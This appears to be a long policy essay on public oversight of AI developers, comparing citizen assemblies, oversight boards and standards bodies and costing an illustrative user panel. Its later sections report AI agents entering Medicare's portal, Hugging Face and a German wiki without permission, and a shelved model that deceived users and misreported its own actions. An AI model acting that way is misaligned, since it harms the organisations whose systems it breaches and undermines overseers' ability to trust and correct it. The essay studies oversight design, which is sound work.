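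Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums and is now at IBM, mentions the council in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) as one possible form of a broader idea. Under this idea, the public would set values and priorities, and experts would put them into practice and handle matters outside public view, such as national security. Rose does not specify a body, a power or a deadline, so the proposal would not require any company to act.

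Values are also hard to separate from their execution. Suppose one setting of a chatbot's safety filter stops 99% of dangerous biology questions but refuses 5% of harmless ones, while a looser setting stops 95% and refuses 1%. Engineers can measure these rates, but choosing between the settings means deciding how many students and doctors to turn away for a little more safety. That is a question of values, though it looks technical, and under Rose's division of labour an engineer would probably settle it without telling anyone.

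Rose argues that public involvement rebuilds trust, and cites Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government adopted new digital tools and ways of communicating. But Taiwan also changed ruling parties in 2016 and contained the coronavirus unusually well in 2020, so the tools may explain only a small part of the rise.

### An oversight board for AI

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos belong to Meta's Oversight Board. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that effective oversight of AI companies needs three components:

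- **Independent and representative overseers.** They can make decisions that bind the company, and it must respond publicly to their other recommendations. The company cannot take back their funding or punish them, they control their own membership, and they come from many countries and cultures.
- **Outside standards.** The company cannot change these for convenience. They could be commitments it has already made or, as at the Oversight Board, international human rights law.
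- **Transparency.** Everyone can see what the overseers decided, how they decided it and what the company did in response.

They add minimum conditions, including fixed and staggered appointments, dismissal only for cause, and a defined remit with a duty to act. They contrast these conditions with Anthropic's trust, whose members serve one-year terms.

These terms would fix several weaknesses of the water industry's challenge groups, because water companies could close the groups or bury their reports. But a company would have to accept the terms voluntarily, and Meta did so only after several crises. Yoshino and Lemos also have an obvious stake in the model. They report that Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is the board's own count, and it gives small and large concessions equal weight.

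In the proposal, "representative" means geographically and culturally diverse. A body that picks its own members could include people from 20 countries and still consist entirely of lawyers and former ministers. The proposal's minimum terms also omit a right to see internal documents, although Meta had withheld some information from its Oversight Board about special treatment for prominent users.

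Courts and review boards usually act only after a complaint. That works for a deleted post, which the company can restore, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall every copy. An AI board would therefore have to rule on some decisions before the company acted. Human rights law would help the board with questions of privacy or free expression, but no treaty specifies how much evidence of safety a company needs before releasing a model.

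### Assemblies and a scale for judging them

Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation, proposed "platform assemblies" for social media companies in 2021. A company facing a contested question, such as which political adverts to allow, would have an independent organiser draw a sample of people by lot. They would hear evidence, deliberate and recommend a rule. Ovadya later extended the idea to AI. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends paying assembly members and providing childcare and eldercare, so that fewer people refuse. Members would also get briefing papers, trained facilitators, and access to experts and to people with a stake in the decision.

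An assembly of this kind disbands after answering its question, so its members don't check later what the company did. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation and should look instead at lasting publics and how they influence behaviour. A standing panel partly meets this criticism, especially if journalists and campaigners use its records.

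*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, for grading how much power an organisation hands over to the public. At the lowest level, a company decides alone. At higher levels it consults the public, then lets the public decide, and at the highest the public also controls the agenda and the rules of the process. Companies can use the levels as milestones, and outsiders can use them to check a company's claims.

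On this scale, Anthropic's 2023 exercise with 1,000 Americans ranks near the bottom, because the company decided which of the participants' principles to keep. Frazier's council would rank higher because its members make the final choice, although someone else sets the question. An AI oversight board could be effective and still rank low, because it would take real power from managers without giving it to the public.

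A company could also earn a high grade by letting the public decide something trivial, such as its chatbot's default tone of voice. A fair rating should therefore include which decisions the company gave up and how much they mattered to it.

### Assemblies for the whole world

One Project, a nonprofit led by Asana co-founder Justin Rosenstein, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) to put the public in charge of the AI industry. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot would set goals and decide which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body answerable to them would turn those decisions into standards. One Project models GAIA on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends experts to inspect nuclear sites. Local assemblies would deal with questions such as whether a town accepts a data centre.

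GAIA would depend mostly on governments to enforce its decisions, through control of advanced chips, existing laws, taxes and conditions on subsidies. One Project argues that China does not need to take part, because a few democratic states already control the chip supply. The plan therefore depends heavily on the United States, whose president opposes binding AI rules.

One Project also wants the public to own governing stakes in large AI companies. Mother Jones asked B Cavello of the Aspen Institute about similar plans from Senator Bernie Sanders and others. Cavello said that relying on partial ownership was "sort of accepting defeat" on other kinds of regulation.

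The recommendations of France's citizens' convention on climate were not binding, although One Project says they were and cites the convention as evidence that assemblies work. President Macron immediately rejected three of the convention's 149 proposals, and his government later weakened many others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. The case better supports writing down in advance what a government or company must do with an assembly's conclusions.

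One Project also cites a poll by Blue Rose Research in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules. "Helping" could mean anything from being surveyed to holding a veto. Frazier points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge different proposals.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global assembly for a different reason. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), they compare the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will.

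Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a developer, racing ahead is worth 4, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The developer should slow down if it sees at least a 40% chance that all its rivals will do the same. With four rivals, each 80% likely to keep its word independently of the others, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A small loss of trust can restart the race. If each rival is only 75% likely to keep its word, the chance falls to 32% and the developer races.

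Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly independent of both the developers and the evaluators could be a more credible witness. But its members could not see inside a data centre and would still rely on evaluators for the facts, so they could add most by helping to choose the evaluators and the thresholds. The argument also assumes that every developer prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A developer that would rather win would have more reason to race once it had proof that the others had slowed down.

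### Two designs without a panel

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it regulates and supervised by a federal agency.

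Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. They also report a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For example, if two public members of a board with 12 public and nine industry members started advising AI companies, members with industry ties would have a majority of 11 to 10. The board should recheck every member's ties each year, using a test like the one the German court applied to broadcasting councils.

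Public governors of this kind qualify because they do not work for the industry. Nobody has asked the public to choose them, and they need not resemble the public. Besides specifying the board's composition, Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the standards, and companies to fund shared testing tools. Each company would also promise funding and access to its models in the same multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A panel's contract could include the same clause, since panels have often had funding or information but not both.

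In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask developers to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop the system that has been used or tested, or else an admission that nobody has used or tested one.

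One company can take the first step alone by publishing a "governance map" of who holds each power and who can override them, a register of decisions, and how long each new model took to build and to check. A later contract would give outside supervisors the authority to stop certain actions, such as a very large training run, and a fund shared by all the developers would pay them. A law would then make the arrangement permanent.

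Users have no role in this design, but the map could help a user panel. South East Water's panel asked which leader would speak for the company in an outage and never got a name. The register would also record how many decisions changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more revealing than the number of times someone stopped a system.

They support their proposal for a small first step by citing 50 older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, and find that nearly all began as one rule adopted by one party. This is some evidence for starting small, but a list of well-known safeguards leaves out those that began small and then disappeared.

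| Proposal | Source of its authority | Who chooses members | What members see | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's AI Constitution Council | Federal purchasing rules | Lottery | A briefing by government and industry experts | It loses federal contracts |
| Representative AI governance | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| AI oversight board | The company's own commitment | Existing members | No stated right to documents | It breaks a public promise |
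| Platform assembly | The company's invitation | Lottery | Briefings, experts and stakeholders | Depends on what it promised |
| Global AI Assembly | Agreement between governments | Lottery | Expert briefings | Governments may use laws, taxes or chip controls |

### What Washington has considered since October

New proposals in the United States have mostly concerned licences, evaluators and seats on boards. On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, but had not introduced it as a bill by late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. The company's board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist.

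The advocate would presumably get the same information as the other directors, but could lose every vote. Who appoints the advocate would also matter a great deal, since a company could pick someone agreeable if it made the appointment itself.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would place outside evaluators inside AI developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A panel could supply one such tool by asking managers in public what they did about each of the evaluators' findings.

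The president would probably veto a law that created a panel. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin suggests using legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. Frazier's council might fit into such a bill more easily than a new regulator would, because the council concerns how the government spends its own money.

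### Objections and replies

#### Technical judgement

Critics doubt that lay people can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. One Project replies that citizens would only set goals and limits, and points to the Irish assemblies that considered same-sex marriage and abortion before the country voted on them. But those assemblies dealt with largely moral questions, so they are weak evidence of how well citizens would handle technical ones.

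The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. It argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what risks society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. In an emergency, officials should make the decisions, within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.

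A panel can set the acceptable level of risk and leave the estimates to experts, but this division does not settle the decision when the experts disagree. Suppose a panel would accept a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident but not one in 100, and the evaluators' estimates range from one to the other. Members cannot work out which estimate is right, but they can decide who bears the burden of proof, for example by requiring two independent teams to put the risk below the limit before the company goes ahead.

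#### Secrets

If each of 100 panel members had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With four technical staff, it would be about 4%. So the full panel should not see anything that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of information for their standards body: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. They want to set the tiers before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has defined the limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that secrecy should cover a record's contents but never its existence. A panel could then learn that a manager had overridden a safety warning, and ask why, without reading the test that prompted the warning.

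Many of a panel's most useful questions involve no dangerous secrets. For example, members can ask how much time the testers had and how many of their requests the company refused.

#### Speed

South East Water took 28 working days, more than five weeks, to publish its plan after an emergency session. That is longer than the 30 days Hassabis's standards body would have to test a model. One Project says an assembly can produce a policy in weeks, but that would still be too slow to approve every release.

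Panels can work at their own pace if they set rules in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level. Experts can also be slow. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A panel of users would not have diagnosed the problem, but it could have insisted beforehand that staff report unexplained traffic to somebody senior within a week, and checked later whether they did.

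Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests working at three speeds. AI models would consult huge numbers of people and produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss and correct it in online meetings. Local and national assemblies, leading to a global one, could later ratify or replace it. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which can make violations embarrassing. Some embarrassment probably wouldn't deter a developer under pressure to release a product.

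#### Non-users and other countries

A panel of ChatGPT subscribers cannot represent a translator who has lost work to ChatGPT and refuses to use it. Frazier's council avoids this problem by drawing members from the whole American population, but its choices would shape models used by people in other countries, who would have no seat on it.

A world assembly of 100 people that matched the global population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. American politicians would probably not accept that, and members from authoritarian countries might not be able to speak freely. Yoshino and Lemos ask for global representation but don't specify how to divide the seats, which is the hardest part.

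AI tools can sort the views of far more people than any assembly could seat, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who answers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes such tools and presents them as a remedy for unrepresentative samples. Suppose half the population uses a chatbot, and 60% of users but only 30% of non-users favour a change. True support is then 45%. A survey of a million users would give a figure very close to 60%, while a random sample of 100 people from the whole population would usually come within ten points of 45%.

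Anthropic's AI interviewer reached nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in one week of 2025, according to Landemore, but all of them used Claude. The models that summarise the answers may add their own bias. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries.

Landemore accepts that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. In the United States, that correction took from 1788 to 1920, which is too long to wait if AI changes as quickly as she expects.

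#### Publicity

Rose argues that involving the public would ease anxiety about AI and increase its adoption. A company that pays for a panel for those reasons will be disappointed if the panel alarms people, and may look for members who are less likely to raise concerns. The developers' record of one-off consultations is a reason for suspicion. Landemore wants Meta to turn its forums into a permanent institution.

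A company can claim to listen without proving it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their test to require evidence that a company can't invent, such as a stop that someone has tested under independent observation. A panel could apply the same standard to the company's replies in its reports.

Large developers might also welcome a panel because smaller rivals could not afford one. Bogen co-wrote a paper warning that outside assessment can create "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. If a panel cost $5 million a year, the expense would be minor for Anthropic, but a start-up might have to dismiss 20 engineers. Any law that requires panels should therefore apply only to developers above a certain size, or let smaller ones share a panel.

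## A worked design for one AI developer

No frontier AI developer seems to have a standing panel that its users chose, so the design below is an illustration. No company has agreed to it, and its numbers are assumptions.

The imaginary developer sells a chatbot and AI agents in many countries and has annual revenue of $20 billion. It signs a contract with an independent charity, which runs the panel and can sue if the company breaks the terms. The boldest assumption is that the company would sign. Alyeska refused a citizens' group until an oil spill ruined its reputation, and an AI developer might also sign only after an embarrassment. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it wanted to "rebuild trust" with Australians after its models had entered government websites without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

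### Purpose and members

The illustrative panel examines whether the company's public statements are true, whether it treats its users fairly, and whether it has kept its own safety promises. The panel does not test models, because its sixty members are ordinary members of the public. They can ask why the company never published a safety report it had promised, but they can't judge whether a safety report used the right tests.

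The charity draws the 60 members by lot, ten each from the United States, Brazil, Germany, Nigeria, India and Indonesia. In each country, five have used the company's products in the past month and five have not. Quotas cover age, education and whether people have had a serious problem with an AI product. Members serve two years, and half leave each year.

With ten seats per country, a German has much better odds of a place than an Indian, and most of the world has no seat. The panel therefore can't claim to speak for humanity. It also shouldn't treat its votes as a poll, because even a simple random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Its members are more useful for noticing things that the company's staff overlook. For example, a member in Jakarta might ask why the complaint form is only in English.

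Each member receives $400 a day for 12 days, or $4,800 a year. This is modest pay in Germany but more than many Nigerians earn in a year, so some members will badly want to keep their seats. The company must have no say in who stays, and nobody may serve twice.

### Powers and the duty to notify

Any 15 members can summon a named executive, who must appear within 14 days. The company answers written questions within 30 days and gives reasons. The panel publishes its own reports without asking permission. If 40 members vote for it, the panel can start an outside inquiry into whether the company misled the public or broke a promise. The charity picks the investigators, and the company must open its records to them.

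Members meet too rarely to approve each model, so they cannot block or delay a release.

The right to summon an executive is of little use to people who don't know that anything has happened. The contract could therefore add a duty to notify the panel's staff:

- The company reports any case in which one of its systems entered or altered an outside organisation's computers without permission. It does so within five working days of recording the case, and states whether it has told that organisation.
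- It gives 30 days' notice of a major release, with the safety conditions the model has to meet.
- If it cancels a release or pauses training for safety reasons, it explains why within five working days.

A company will probably resist this duty more than any other clause, so it is worth knowing how much difference the duty would make.

### Money, information and an end date

Before the first meeting, the company pays about $6 million into the charity's account to cover three years' costs, plus a $1 million reserve for inquiries. The company cannot take the money back. Anything left at the end goes to consumer groups, so managers save nothing by keeping the panel idle.

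Most of the panel's papers are public, some are embargoed, and a few, including new incident notices, are for its staff only. Members learn the dates and whether the company has told the victim, but not who the victim is until the fault is fixed.

Members train for two days in January and meet for two days each in March, June, September and December. They keep two more days free for urgent business. They meet in their own countries, ten to a room, with a video link between the rooms.

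The contract ends after three years unless the panel passes a test that both sides agree on before the first meeting. The test does not consider whether members enjoyed the panel. Six months before the end, a national consumer body appoints a reviewer to read the challenge log. The panel passes only if the reviewer finds at least three changes that outsiders can verify, that the company had not already planned, and that nobody else had asked for. At least one must have cost the company a significant amount.

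A company that wanted to get rid of the panel could refuse everything for three years. The reviewer should publish those refusals and judge whether the panel asked poor questions or the company gave poor reasons. The panel should close in either case, because users gain nothing from a panel that the company ignores. Some of the leftover money should pay for a final check a year later, or managers will have no reason to keep promises that fall due after the last session.

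### What the illustrative panel would cost

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 people, 12 days, $400 a day | $288,000 |
| Staff | Six people at $200,000 each | $1,200,000 |
| Recruitment, translation and meetings | A rough estimate | $500,000 |
| Total | | $1,988,000 |

The panel would cost about $2 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's $20 billion annual revenue. OpenAI has spent more than $500,000 a day searching its records for misbehaviour by its own agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so four days of that search cost at least as much as the panel would in a year.

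The meeting estimate depends on the video link. Flying 60 people to one city four times a year, at $2,500 a trip, would cost $600,000 by itself. The other assumptions could also be wrong, and some matter much more than others.

| If this changes | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Members' pay doubles | $2.3 million |
| Recruitment, translation and meetings cost twice as much | $2.5 million |
| Staff costs double | $3.2 million |
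| The panel delays one release by one day | $4.7 million |

The last row assumes that a new model raises revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, so each day of delay costs about $2.7 million. Staff are the largest item in the budget, but one day of delay would cost more than the whole budget. This is another reason to deny the panel a veto and to let the 30 days' notice run during the company's own tests. A delay may well be worth the money if a model is dangerous, but experts should make that judgement.

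If the company has 200 million users, the panel costs about a cent per user per year, so expense is a weak objection. A more serious objection is that the panel might change nothing. Two events of 2026 give some idea of when it could make a difference.

### The Medicare disclosures

Suppose that OpenAI had set up the illustrative panel in January 2026, with a regular session on 5 and 6 September. Hindsight makes the design look better than it is, since it is easy to write a clause for an incident that has already happened.

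Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Some accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

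Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that on 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the hack. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Panel without a duty to notify it | Panel with the duty |
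|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Knows nothing | Knows nothing, because the company hasn't noticed |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident | Knows nothing | Its staff are due a notice by 19 August |
| 5–6 September | The panel's regular session | Can ask whether any victims are still unaware | Can ask why this victim is still unaware |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Knows nothing | Can ask whom the company told, and how |
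| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | Learns with everyone else | Can publish its questions and the replies |
| 6 October | Parliament questions Kwon | Has little to add | Can give MPs a dated record |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia. Even with the duty, the panel could have shortened that delay by at most 22 days, from 19 August to 10 September, because most of it came before the company knew what its agent had done.

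The panel's staff could still have asked OpenAI in August, "Why haven't you told them?" Kwon said at the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". A lay panel member could have reached that conclusion without knowing how the agent got in.

The change also seems to have been easy to make. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now notifies those affected at once, and that it told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. But the prime minister had already complained in public by then, and a private question from a panel would have put much less pressure on the company.

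Staff who knew that a government was unaware of a breach could question the company but not warn the government, which is a weakness in the design. The contract should let the panel's director tell the victim if the company hasn't done so within ten working days of recording the incident. In this case, that deadline would have been 26 August, 15 days before the email.

If OpenAI had no duty to notify the panel, members would have had one good opportunity to question the company, at their September session. By then they would have known that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, because the company disclosed the attack in July. They could have asked whether the agents had entered anyone else's systems and whether all the victims knew. Managers might have declined to answer, but if they had answered falsely, the answer would have been on record when Albanese spoke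 18 days later. The email went out four days after the session anyway, so the panel could hardly have sped it up.

Victims may want secrecy too. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so publicity was by then less likely to help another intruder. The panel should wait until a fault is fixed before publishing, but it shouldn't have to wait until publication suits everyone involved.

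#### Why voluntary reporting is not enough

OpenAI introduced reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify outsiders, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. The Medicare incident would probably have counted as complex, so the rules would not have set a date for disclosing it.

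The company also decides what is worth reporting. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later explained that it was not a security incident. The panel's duty should therefore apply whenever a system enters someone else's computers without permission, whether or not the company considers the case serious.

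By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The panel's sixty part-time members could not usefully discuss each one. Their staff could instead publish the median number of days between recording an incident and telling the victim, and members could question managers about the slowest cases.

Australia may soon make part of this duty law. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A planned regulator could penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly", a term that does not specify a number of days. Once a company has to write such a notice, sending a copy to the panel's staff takes almost no extra work. The contract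 would still matter in countries without such a law.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026 as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

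Without a duty to notify it, the panel would have learned this from the news. If the developer had been required to give 30 days' notice of a planned release, the notice would have been due between 1 September and 1 October, because *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the planned date only as October. Members might have had the notice for almost four weeks before the cancellation, or the release might have been cancelled before the notice was due.

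If the notice had come in time, the panel could have asked what conditions the model had to meet and who would decide. This would not have changed the decision, because OpenAI stopped the release itself, but it might have made the announcement more informative. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high", but outsiders cannot check a standard they haven't seen. A panel that had been asking about the release in September would also be tempted to claim credit for stopping it, so the challenge log should credit OpenAI.

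Rai cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. After the announcement, users had their own question: how often had the predecessor misreported its own actions, and had OpenAI told the people using it? Engineers comparing the two versions may see this as an internal measurement, but to someone who relies on the older one for bookkeeping, it is a fact about a product they are paying for.

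The duty to give notice would have made more difference to the next release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Notice would have been due on 18 October, giving members a month to ask whether the new model had passed the tests that the shelved one failed. Without notice, they would have had to call an urgent session after the launch or wait for the regular one on 5 December. At most, they could have got OpenAI to publish a comparison of the two models on the same measures or, if it had already published one, a plainer explanation.

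OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models after an incident on 20 September. That incident did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September, so a five-day duty to notify would have gained the panel little or nothing. But the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had fixed the problem, and by mid-November it had resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The panel exists to follow up promises like this one, though a company's confidence is hard to check. Members could ask who made the decision, when, and on what evidence, but they would need evaluators to tell them whether the evidence was good.

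### Work that others must do

The panel could not have discovered the Medicare incident. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of agent runs, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have noticed without the company's email. The developer has to find such incidents, and auditors or embedded evaluators then have to check that its records are complete. A duty to notify covers only what the company records, so without that check a company could meet the duty by not looking very hard for incidents.

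The Australian government caused some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A panel that oversees OpenAI should not investigate a government agency, so parliament has to ask about those nine days. Services Australia was responsible for repairing the portal, with help from the country's cyber security agency.

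Testing models also requires specialists. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government plans to have Australia's AI Safety Institute assess models independently. The Australian Computer Society wants the government to specify what skills those testers need, which is more urgent than whether they are representative of users.

The planned regulator and the courts would be responsible for punishment. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. A court would need expert evidence to decide which steps were reasonable. The panel could provide evidence of when managers received its questions and what they replied.
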